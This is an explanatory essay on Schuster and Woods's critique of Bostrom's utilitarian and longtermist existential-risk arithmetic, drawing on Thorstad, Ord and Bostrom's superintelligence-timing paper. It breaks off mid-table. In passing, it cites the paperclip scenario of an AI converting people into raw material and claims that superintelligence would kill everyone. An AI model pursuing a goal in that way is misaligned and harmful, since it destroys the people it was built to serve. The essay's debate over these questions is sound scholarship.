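# Derek Woods's critique of utilitarian and longtermist value calculations in existential risk thought

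## What calculation do Woods and Schuster object to?

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's *Calamity Theory* (2021) critiques existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with how humanity might go extinct or lose its future for good. Much of the field's early work came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom argued that the future could hold so many people that even a minute cut in the chance of extinction does more good than almost anything else. His argument rests on a simple multiplication. Schuster and Woods, who come from literary and environmental studies, think this calculation is a poor guide to what matters in a catastrophe.

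Woods teaches communication and media at McMaster University in Ontario. According to his McMaster profile, *Derek Woods*, he took a first degree in English and forest science, then a doctorate in English and critical theory at Rice University, and he wants dialogue between the sciences and humanities "for the sake of anti-capitalist climate politics". Schuster is a professor of English at Western University, also in Ontario, and has worked for years on the extinction of animals and humans. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, Woods called Schuster the book's first author and said he took the lead because of that work. Woods was drawn to the subject partly because technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn had put millions of dollars into it, and he thought that studying the field might teach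 him something about "the ideology of Silicon Valley".

Schuster and Woods give each of their three critiques a chapter: "Endgame Philosophy", "Probability and Speculation" and "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk". In the last, they complain that nobody in the field asks what "existential" means, although the word has a long history in philosophy that starts from mortal, bodily life. Woods told The Good Robot that the book "focuses a lot on the early model", meaning the field's philosophical roots in Bostrom, and that many people who now work under the same name do policy-relevant risk analysis that makes little use of it. This matches the history in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, where Beard and Torres divide the field into three waves and describe only the first as built on a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. Woods criticizes the early model anyway, which Bostrom set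 out in three papers published in 2002, 2003 and 2013, because popular lectures and magazine articles still draw on it.

### The definition

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten, how badly they would hurt each person, and how probable they are. A world war fought with conventional weapons is global, but Bostrom counts it as "endurable" because humanity could recover. A genocide that wipes out a people is "terminal" but local. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it came about, it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom also describes the worst disasters of history as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of the species, a phrase that has drawn much criticism.

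Schuster said on the podcast that he and Woods spent a lot of the book unpacking that definition. The definition mentions neither human beings nor life in general. Bostrom explains why in the 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He argues that a biological species need not be the same as what we have reason to value, so if our descendants changed themselves into something else, that might be no loss and could be very desirable.

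The word "potential" matters even more. In 2002 Bostrom named four kinds of existential disaster, and only one of them, the "bang", is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on in some form but never develops into posthumanity, Bostrom's term for a society of beings with far greater physical and mental capacities and much longer lives. In "shrieks" and "whimpers", posthumanity arrives but turns out narrow, or slowly decays. So a world in which people remain roughly as they are, for as long as the Earth lasts, can count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of what can be lost therefore includes a hope for posthumanity that comes from transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take people past their present biological limits.

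*Democratising Risk*, another critical work on the field, warns in general terms that abstract and ambiguous definitions can mask moral assumptions. But by 2013 Bostrom was saying openly that existential risk is partly an evaluative notion, since calling a future "flawed" requires some view of what a good one would be.

Probability in these papers means a reasonable person's degree of belief on the evidence available. Bostrom, for example, classes the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people feared that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and those who had to decide could not rule this out at the time. Physicists now know that it could not have happened. On this definition, a danger that nobody has shown to be impossible gets a probability above zero, which can then be multiplied.

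### Astronomical waste

The multiplier in this calculation depends on how much the future is worth. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) calculates that worth under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. On that view, a happy person who never gets to exist is a loss, and a star that shines on empty planets is a wasted resource.

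In the paper, Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean more than ten trillion potential lives lost. For minds run on computers instead of brains, Bostrom put the loss at around 10²⁹ potential lives a second, assuming that technology could get 10⁴² operations a second from one star and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷.

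Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of never settling space matters more than settling it quickly. His reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. (A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 people has the same expected value as saving ten for certain.) Suppose that a settled supercluster could support people for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would then lose one per cent of the total. Never settling it would lose everything, so lowering the probability of that failure by one percentage point would gain one per cent of the total, as much as the delay would lose. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

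Nobody alive can speed up or delay space settlement by more than years or decades, so almost any effect on whether it happens outweighs every effect on when. A total utilitarian should therefore put safety before speed. Bostrom simplifies the utilitarian instruction to maximise expected well-being to "Minimize existential risk!" Later writers have accordingly shifted the meaning of "astronomical waste". As the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes, they typically use the term for the lives lost if expansion fails, although Bostrom coined it for the losses caused by delay.

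### The sum itself, and maxipok

Numbers based on settling a supercluster are hard to believe, but Bostrom's 2013 paper also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on space travel. It begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He saw a much bigger one between the 99 per cent war and extinction, because the surviving one per cent could go on to have a history many times longer than humanity's so far.

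Bostrom puts figures on that history. Let the Earth stay habitable for another billion years, with a billion people living on it at any time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Now imagine a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9.999999 per cent. As a fraction, that is 10⁻⁸. Then:

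10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The project is worth 100 million lives in expectation, or "a hundred times the value of a million human lives" in Bostrom's words, and the arithmetic is correct.

In a second example in the same passage, Bostrom assumes 10⁵² possible lives, most of them run on computers, gives that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and reduces existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. The paper gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but the factors multiply to 10³⁰. The printed figure understates Bostrom's case, so his conclusion survives, but it is a little unnerving that an error of a factor of ten billion makes no visible difference to a moral argument.

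Bostrom therefore suggests that one might rank even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above the certain provision of any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. He offers a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. It differs from the better-known maximin rule, which is to pick the action with the best worst case. Because some risk of extinction will always remain, following maximin would mean planning as if extinction were certain, and Bostrom says that we should then start partying.

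Bostrom hedges maxipok more than its reputation suggests. He calls it "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are plainly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He means it to help people set priorities when they act from impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. A parent deciding how to spend an evening is not in that position, nor is a government that owes particular duties to its citizens. But the hedge doesn't change the calculation. If the numbers are roughly right, other ends must be very weighty to count for much in allocating research grants or charitable money.

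The reasoning has since become central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. Not everyone who takes the long-run future seriously accepts the figures. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the corrected figures are far lower.

### Which premises carry the result

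Bostrom openly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He presents these assumptions as the simplest case and does not try to settle whether they are true.

The total can grow without limit because the calculation adds lives up. Someone who thought that a good future needs only enough people, living well enough, would have no reason to care whether it held 10¹⁵ lives or 10¹⁶. The premise about people who do not yet exist matters just as much. The rival person-affecting view holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If we count only the roughly six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote the 2003 paper, the same 10⁻⁸ cut in risk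 is worth 60 lives, compared with 100 million when future people are included.

Bostrom recognized this at the time. He wrote that, on a person-affecting view, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each living person. That would be a huge disaster, but one comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without overriding every other goal. The numbers become very large again if some people now alive will live long enough to enjoy the settled universe, and Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1 per cent. Even then the advice changes, because people who are ageing need the technology soon, and speed must again be weighed against safety.

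The other two premises concern probability. In 2013 Bostrom reported that people who had looked into the matter typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and added that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. The worst risks may lie in speculative scenarios for which no rigorous method yields a precise probability. Bostrom replies that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a cave has a hungry lion in it has a reason to stay out.

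That is fair, but the lion is only a reason for caution. The calculation also requires an estimate of how much a given action changes the risk, in this case by one part in a hundred million. No one could observe a change that small, so someone has to judge it, and any error in that judgment is multiplied by 10¹⁶ along with everything else.

Finally, the calculation treats tiny probabilities like any others. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing extinction has a hundred times the expected value of saving a million people for certain, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail. A defender would say that taking large stakes seriously means accepting this result. Bostrom concedes in a note that theories of this kind have important unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities and with infinite values, but he leaves those problems aside.

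Some of these premises can be relaxed. Bostrom argues that the conclusion still holds with a moderate discount on future goods, and for people who value friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure, so long as some large part of what they value can be added up. In the 2013 paper he also lists reasons for preventing extinction that do not depend on adding up lives, among them the philosopher Robert Adams's idea that we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project. He accepts, however, that the priority of preventing extinction may vary a great deal between these outlooks. A person who rejects the multiplication can therefore still think extinction would be terrible, but has to give up the claim that preventing it outranks nearly everything else.

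In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay for Heidelberg University's research centre CAPAS, Schuster agrees with Bostrom that existential risks need urgent study. But he objects, on behalf of himself and Woods, that Bostrom's work rests on a narrow set of principles: "utilitarian maximization, probabilistic scenario planning, and transhumanist advocacy". The first two are plainly present in Bostrom's calculation and the subjective probabilities it uses. The transhumanism is easier to find in his definition of existential risk, and in his estimates that include computer minds across the universe, than in his figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes only ordinary people living normal lifespans on Earth. Schuster and Woods argue that the three principles together bias the field towards spectacular disasters and technological rescue, and away from what Schuster calls "the hard,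 everyday work of building a shared world together".

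## Does counting future lives make past and present harms look small?

Schuster and Woods think that Bostrom's calculation makes atrocities look small. Laid out as an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. How much a catastrophe matters depends on how much it changes the total value of the future.
2. The future could be so large that a catastrophe changes the total noticeably only if it ends intelligent life or permanently stunts it.
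3. The genocides, colonial famines and pandemics of the past did neither, and global heating probably won't.
4. So none of them matters much.

Anyone who finds that conclusion intolerable has to reject a premise, and Schuster and Woods reject the first.

### "Mere ripples"

In the passage that critics quote most often, from his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak, earthquakes, droughts, both world wars, influenza, smallpox, the black plague and AIDS. He argues that people have lived through disasters like these many times, and that trial and error has shaped their attitudes to risk. Nobody can learn about extinction that way, so those habits may be a poor guide to it. He then adds that, tragic as these events were for the people immediately affected, even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

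Bostrom gives two reasons for calling the disasters ripples. They "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness", and they didn't settle the long-term fate of the species. The claim about suffering is more shocking, and the point about trial and error doesn't need it. When Bostrom restated the passage in 2006 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he kept the comparison to ripples but dropped the line about suffering and happiness and changed the two world wars to "wars".

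The Second World War is an awkward case for Bostrom's historical claim about the species' fate. The war, which he counts among the ripples, produced the atomic bomb, and he classes the first bomb test as an existential risk.

Woods made a related complaint on The Good Robot, where he called it "strangely ahistorical" to imagine an extinction in the far future and then use it to rewrite the significance of colonial genocide and the wars of the twentieth century. He attributes this thinking to Bostrom and to Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. In their model, he said, past genocides fall outside the definition of existential risk and appear as "blips" on the way to greater intelligence. (Bostrom's word was "ripples".) Woods called such language "pretty offensive", even to people who were not direct victims of that violence.

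Woods draws here on Kyle Powys Whyte, an Indigenous environmental scholar. According to Woods, Whyte finds it strange that settlers have begun to worry about apocalypse, when Indigenous people have been living through the end of their world for centuries because of colonialism. Woods wants that history to shape what counts as an existential risk.

Whyte's point is compatible with Bostrom's category. A people can lose its world while the species survives, so researchers who study human extinction need a separate term for it. But Whyte's point counts against treating the end of the world as something nobody has experienced. Peoples who survived conquest know a good deal about how a society carries on afterwards. That knowledge bears on whether humanity would recover from a collapse, which Bostrom has to judge before he can call a disaster "endurable".

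In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the third chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods add the COVID-19 pandemic and "the growing miseries of global heating" to the harms that Bostrom wouldn't count as properly existential. That is fair if they mean the pandemic and the heating that people have lived through. But Schuster acknowledges in his CAPAS essay that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes pandemics and runaway global heating. Bostrom leaves out the milder cases because humanity would survive them, and those cases have caused most of the suffering so far.

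### False, callous or harmful?

The objection mixes three complaints: that the ranking is false, that it is callous, and that it directs money and attention to the wrong places. Each complaint needs different evidence.

A defender can answer the charge of falsehood by saying that a larger loss doesn't make a smaller one trivial. Someone can think extinction would be worse than the Holocaust without thinking the Holocaust a minor matter, and each victim still counts as one life in Bostrom's sum. The first three steps of the argument show only that these catastrophes matter much less than extinction, so step 4 doesn't follow from them.

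When money is limited, though, always ranking a harm second can be as bad as not counting it. On the 2013 figures, preventing a disaster that kills 100 million people is worth no more than lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. As long as anyone could find another reduction of that size at a lower price, preventing the disaster would have to wait. A defender who finds this unacceptable needs to reject either the figures or the method of multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives.

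The sum also leaves out who did what to whom. A genocide and an earthquake with the same death toll count the same. But people who commit a genocide, or profit from it, owe something to the survivors, and happiness a million years from now doesn't fulfill that obligation. A strict utilitarian can answer that such obligations matter only through their effects on well-being, but most people don't believe that. This part of the objection would hold even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right.

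The critic Émile Torres has gone further and argued that longtermists would have to commit atrocities if doing so prevented extinction. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, answers that philosophers have long made this objection to every view that judges acts by their consequences, and that longtermism need not rest on utilitarianism. He also points out that longtermists prioritize peace and disarmament. He grants, however, that Bostrom has some unusual ethical views and that the early papers were perhaps too contrarian in style.

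Schuster largely has that style in mind when he calls the field's methods "unnecessarily callous" about mass violence. He is right that the callousness is unnecessary, because one can argue for preventing extinction without calling anything a ripple. Belfield thinks Ord has done so. Ord defines existential risk in terms of the "destruction of humanity's potential" and proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with that potential before adopting radical enhancement or settling much of space. If people then chose to stay human and stay on Earth, longtermists would not necessarily consider that a catastrophe.

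Ord's definition of existential catastrophe drops Bostrom's requirement of posthumanity, but it still excludes past genocides because humanity's potential survived them. Woods can therefore reasonably treat Ord and Bostrom together on this point.

The complaint about money is harder to judge. Torres charges that longtermists are committed to giving to the rich instead of the extremely poor, and calls this a form of white supremacy. Belfield replies that a donation to scientists in a rich country may still be meant to help future generations, much as malaria vaccine research benefits people far from the laboratory. He adds that neglecting future people is what resembles racism and colonialism, because they have no vote and no way to affect us.

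Belfield's analogy works well for people who will be born and suffer from what we do, such as those who inherit a hotter planet. It works less well for the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's sum. If extinction prevents a person from ever existing, it isn't obvious that there is anyone who has been exploited.

Woods's evidence, the money from technology billionaires, shows who was interested but not whether the money went to the wrong place. To show that it did, he would need to know what the donors would have done with it otherwise. They might have given it to a malaria charity or spent it on themselves.

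Cremer and Kemp, who criticize the field from inside it in *Democratising Risk*, warn of a different harm, which they call "response risk". The field's scholars could recommend responses that leave humanity worse off. Cremer and Kemp say that this risk is high and that history offers many precedents. Schuster gave a possible example on the podcast, where he described hearing a well-known scholar of existential risk lecture about making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. Schuster said that most such volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that he heard nothing about asking them.

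Cremer and Kemp want scholars to state their moral and empirical assumptions, use newer methods of risk assessment, bring in more varied approaches, and make the field's judgments more democratic. They call bad responses an existential risk themselves, so they evidently still want to prevent existential catastrophes. Schuster and Woods also want wider participation, but they go further and reject the utilitarian measure of value.

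Some leaders of the field's institutions accept part of this. In the comments under Belfield's post, a co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk agreed that a mostly elite group from rich countries would probably miss important values and lack legitimacy. He also objected strongly to the accusation of white supremacy, which he said makes it impossible to discuss the ideas.

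### Does the definition rank lives by intelligence?

Schuster and Woods also object to what the calculation is supposed to protect, "Earth-originating intelligent life". Schuster told The Good Robot that intelligence has become the "unit of value" here, although Bostrom never really defines it beyond narrow, scientific reasoning. Schuster thinks emotional, artistic and social intelligence are just as important. Woods added that people in the field switch between talking about intelligence, humans and civilization, so it is unclear what they are trying to save.

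The wording matters in some cases. Suppose that machines kill everyone and build a lasting civilization. Earth-originating intelligent life survives, because the machines came from Earth. Whether this is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition depends on whether the machines' future fulfils enough of the "potential" he refers to, and so perhaps on whether they are conscious and live well. Most people would call it a catastrophe without knowing the answer. Suppose instead that a disease kills all humans and spares every other species. If nothing as intelligent ever evolves again, this is a total loss in Bostrom's terms, even though whales and elephants survive.

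In *Lives Worth Living*, an essay that Schuster and Woods discuss in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the theorist Claire Colebrook argues that Bostrom identifies humanity with intelligence, so that losing intelligence counts as extinction while other mass killing is "merely" genocide. Colebrook thinks this permits people to rank lives by intelligence. Schuster and Woods agree, and note that Bostrom doesn't discuss the long history of violence by people who thought themselves more intelligent than their victims. They fear a theory that places some humans above others and, eventually, enhanced beings above all humans.

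Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't support the charge as it stands. He counts all 10¹⁶ lives equally, regardless of intelligence. Total utilitarianism adds up well-being, and a person with a severe cognitive disability can have as much well-being as a professor. It is also possible to single out intelligence without ranking anyone, because only intelligent beings can deflect an asteroid. Someone who cared mainly about whales could want intelligent life to survive for that reason.

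Colebrook's case is stronger against the rest of Bostrom's writing than against his arithmetic. Bostrom hopes for posthumans, and if their greater capacities allow more well-being, each posthuman life would add more to the total than a human one, so a utilitarian would have to prefer it. His 2002 paper also lists "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity's development could stall. By this he means the possibility that people of less intellectual achievement have more children and humanity slowly becomes less intelligent. He expected other developments to make the issue moot long before it had any effect, but a reader who knows the history of eugenics has good reason to be alarmed that he included it.

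Schuster and Woods agree with Colebrook only in part. They point out that everyone, Colebrook included, uses some calculation when reasoning, and that institutions of justice need it to work out rights and reciprocal duties. They would keep calculation for assessing risks but give up the idea that intelligence is one measurable thing. They also want the extinction of animals to count. In the podcast, Schuster cited the Indigenous writer Winona LaDuke, who argues that every animal extinction is bound up with some oppression of people. If LaDuke is right, leaving animals out of the definition also hides some of the human harm.

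### The sum without future people

Much of the justice objection depends on the enormous number of people who might live later. One way to test it is to count only the people alive now. There are about 8 billion of them, so a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At the current rate of roughly 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, that many people die in about fifteen months. On this measure, the Second World War, which killed tens of millions, is comparable to a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and neither looks small.

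Some writers put the danger from AI far above 1 per cent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would almost certainly kill everyone. Even a much milder forecast, a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, would again give 80 million expected deaths.

If we don't count future people, the tiny cuts in risk discussed in Bostrom's 2013 paper matter much less, and the case for acting depends on how much the action helps. Belfield, however, reports Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk this century and thinks that good policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce the risk by 1 to 10 per cent. If every existential catastrophe killed everybody, reducing the risk by even a hundredth of its size would save about 13 million present lives in expectation.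 That would be a very good use of money, though it would have to compete with other good uses.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does a calculation of this kind himself. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence if they care about how long and how well they will live. He counts their expected remaining years of life, adjusted for quality in some versions, and leaves out future generations.

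The simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy rises when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

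This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent, a figure that depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would fall to 33 per cent. If people cared 3 per cent less about each successive year, the break-even risk in the original case would be about 44 per cent on Bostrom's formulas.

In the later models, people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic timing model is a little over nine years, by which time the risk is still about 19 per cent. Another year of work would lower it by roughly two percentage points, but about one person in forty would die of ordinary causes that year and miss the benefits. Waiting longer would therefore do people alive today more harm than good.

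Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He reasons that researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to test. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He also says that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

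In Bostrom's 2003 paper, reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years, whereas here people stop waiting while they still face a 19 per cent chance of death. Bostrom was so cautious about technology in the earlier paper because he counted future lives, a practice Schuster and Woods distrust. When he leaves those lives out, his calculation favours building superintelligence fairly soon, which Schuster and Woods would hardly welcome.

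Bostrom doesn't present this as his final view. In the preface to the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of existential risk as well, but left that for work that "might never get done". He told a critic in the comments that he would not endorse the present-people standpoint all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view. This did not reassure the mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* (2026) read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

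Bostrom even finds a fairness argument for an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner. But this assumes that the benefits would reach them. Schuster and Woods observe in *Calamity Theory* that people have never had equal access to a new technology, and Bostrom does not address most questions about who would gain in his paper.

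His own figures show how much access matters. If only one person in ten gets the life-extending medicine and the launch carries a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, average life expectancy still rises from 40 years to 88, but for nine people in ten it falls from 40 to 20. This calculation includes no future people. The injustice comes from letting very large gains for a few people make up for losses to everyone else.

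## Can expected value be extended over cosmic time?

Schuster and Woods also object to the length of time over which Bostrom adds up value. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* argues that a cosmic frame gives the end of a process "primacy over any other point in time, including the present". Someone looking back from a settled galaxy wouldn't notice a famine, though nothing mattered more to the people who lived through it. The choice of time scale therefore decides much of the argument before any value is calculated. Woods added on The Good Robot that anyone who looks as far as "some kind of cosmic horizon" has to ask what humans will have become by then.

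They admit that their own preferred scale, the ecology of this planet, also has framing problems, but they think the cosmic scale has a worse problem. Managing a risk makes sense when careful people might avoid the bad outcome altogether. Over a long enough time, nobody avoids extinction, so risk management and utilitarianism become "absurd ways of denying the inevitability of extinction".

The result depends on the period chosen. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives assume a billion more years on Earth. If we stop counting after 100,000 years, closer to the middle-length periods that Schuster and Woods prefer, the same population gives 10¹² lives. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk is then worth 10,000 lives instead of 100 million. But Bostrom could fairly ask why someone born in the year after the cut-off should count for nothing. To answer, Schuster and Woods would have to show that later people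 matter less or will probably never exist.

### The death of the sun

Schuster and Woods compare Bostrom with two philosophers who judged the present from the end of time more openly. In the 1980s Jean-François Lyotard wrote a dialogue, included in his book *The Inhuman*, in which a character called "He" discusses the death of the sun. Other people are left to think about a person's death, but nobody will be left to think about the sun's. "He" calls this "the sole serious question facing humanity today" and describes wars, political tensions and philosophical debates as "dead already". Schuster and Woods read the speech as deliberate exaggeration.

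Ray Brassier makes a similar argument in earnest in *Nihil Unbound*. He grants that people might escape the solar system, but thinks this would only postpone extinction. Eventually every star will burn out and the expansion of the universe will pull matter apart, so that no body, and therefore no mind, can exist. For Brassier, that future extinction "already cancels" the meaning people find in their lives.

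Schuster and Woods use the term "retroactive negation" for letting a far-future extinction cancel the meaning of what happens now. They find the same logic in Ord, and they think Lyotard's list of things that no longer matter resembles Bostrom's ranking of risks. But they also see a large difference between Brassier, who thinks extinction is certain, and Bostrom, who thinks we can avoid it for long enough to become something far greater.

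The difference between Brassier and Bostrom matters more than Schuster and Woods allow. If humanity dies out in a billion years, every good life before then still counts towards Bostrom's total. The two views even lead to opposite conclusions about delaying extinction. Brassier holds that a million-year delay can't rescue the meaning of anything, because the end still comes, while Bostrom counts the extra million years of people's lives as a gain. Bostrom could agree with Schuster and Woods that retroactive negation is a mistake, since a child's happy afternoon is good for the child whatever later happens to the sun. His remark about "mere ripples" comes closest to the attitude they dislike, but his calculation doesn't depend on it.

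Inevitable extinction doesn't refute the calculation either. Saving a 30-year-old patient's life is worthwhile because of the years it adds, even though the patient will eventually die. Bostrom's total for Earth is likewise finite because it counts only the time before an end. Schuster and Woods suspect existential risk theorists of ignoring the inevitable end or quietly substituting an arbitrary earlier date. Bostrom does choose an earlier date in this example, but he states it and explains that Earth will stop being habitable then.

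Their objection to Brassier's claim about the end of the universe is a good one, because he needs the science to be certain, but it also weakens their charge that Bostrom denies the inevitable. They point out that Brassier relies on only two scientific references for a claim about a future that nobody can observe, and that cosmologists such as Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok have defended models in which the universe has no beginning or end. They still hold that the sun will die, but that alone wouldn't kill people who had already moved elsewhere.

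### Unlikely or impossible?

Schuster and Woods also criticize speculation on this scale, using Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns everything on Earth, including people, into raw material. They say that such scenarios may be unlikely or impossible, and that the field has "undertheorized" the difference. They refer back to the book's second chapter for this point and call it a fundamental feature of existential risk.

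In everyday decisions, the difference between a tiny chance and no chance hardly matters, because people sensibly ignore both. It matters enormously when the stakes are as high as the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's larger example. A one in 10³⁰ chance of saving them is worth 10²² lives in expectation, while an impossible rescue is worth none. No experiment or historical record could distinguish a chance that small from zero.

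People in the field have thought about this, however. In *Probing the improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) asked what to do when an argument gives a very low probability but might itself be flawed. They used safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as a test case and concluded that an estimate is suspect if the argument's chance of being flawed is far larger than the probability it gives.

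Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will cause a disaster, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. Suppose also that when there is a mistake, the true chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Ord was working on a version of the problem more than ten years before *Calamity Theory* came out.

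The same reasoning is also a problem for Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in existential risk, because any argument that a project has so small an effect has a much higher chance than 10⁻⁸ of being wrong.

In practice the numbers are still very rough. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a review from within the field, calls such quantification "speculative" and finds that researchers have applied the newer methods only piecemeal. Schuster and Woods are right that the problem remains, though they give the field too little credit for noticing it.

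### A quantitative version of the objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely have to apply that risk to every future century as well as this one. This gives a reason to expect less value from distant centuries, which the scale objection does not. Thorstad argues independently of Woods and Schuster, and he accepts total utilitarianism, which they reject, for the sake of argument.

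In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. After extinction there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Humanity dies out sooner or later in this model too, because the chance of having survived every century shrinks towards zero as the centuries pass. The whole future is worth only 4*v* if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999*v* if it is 0.1 per cent.

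Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 per cent to 18 per cent, and leave later risks alone. If humanity survives the century, it gets *v* for this century and a future worth another 4*v*, or 5*v* altogether. The chance of getting that rises from 80 to 82 per cent:

- before: 0.80 × 5*v* = 4*v*
- after: 0.82 × 5*v* = 4.1*v*

The gain is 0.1*v*, a tenth of the value of one century. If the risk had started at 2 per cent, surviving would be worth 50*v* and cutting the risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival from 98 to 98.2 per cent, so the gain would again be 0.1*v*. In general, surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, and cutting the risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The gain is the product of the two, which is *f* × *v* because *r* cancels out.

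So even abolishing this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of one century. That is still a large gain, since *v* covers billions of lives. But a project that removed a trillionth of the risk would gain only a trillionth of *v*, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Someone could object that cutting a risk from 20 to 18 per cent is harder than cutting it from 2 to 1.8, so we should compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. Thorstad replies that this makes matters worse for the pessimist, because the gain from an absolute cut of size *f* is *f* × *v*/*r*, which shrinks as the risk rises. With Bostrom's population of a billion people and a risk of 20 per cent per century, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with Bostrom's figure of 100 million.

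Thorstad explains the gap in his other paper, on mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk. Bostrom treats a slightly better chance of avoiding catastrophe as a slightly better chance of surviving the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. But for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average less than about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 20 per cent that many longtermists fear for this century. A reduction that sounds tiny therefore requires extraordinary safety from millions of generations, whose choices we can't control.

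Thorstad therefore calls existential risk a problem of coordination between generations. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million. A generation can't bind even its great-grandchildren to be careful, let alone that many later generations.

He also considers whether the model undervalues the future, since later centuries might hold more people or happier ones. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the value of a century stays constant, grows in proportion to time, or grows with the square of time.

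| Risk per century | Constant value | Steady growth | Growth with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* |
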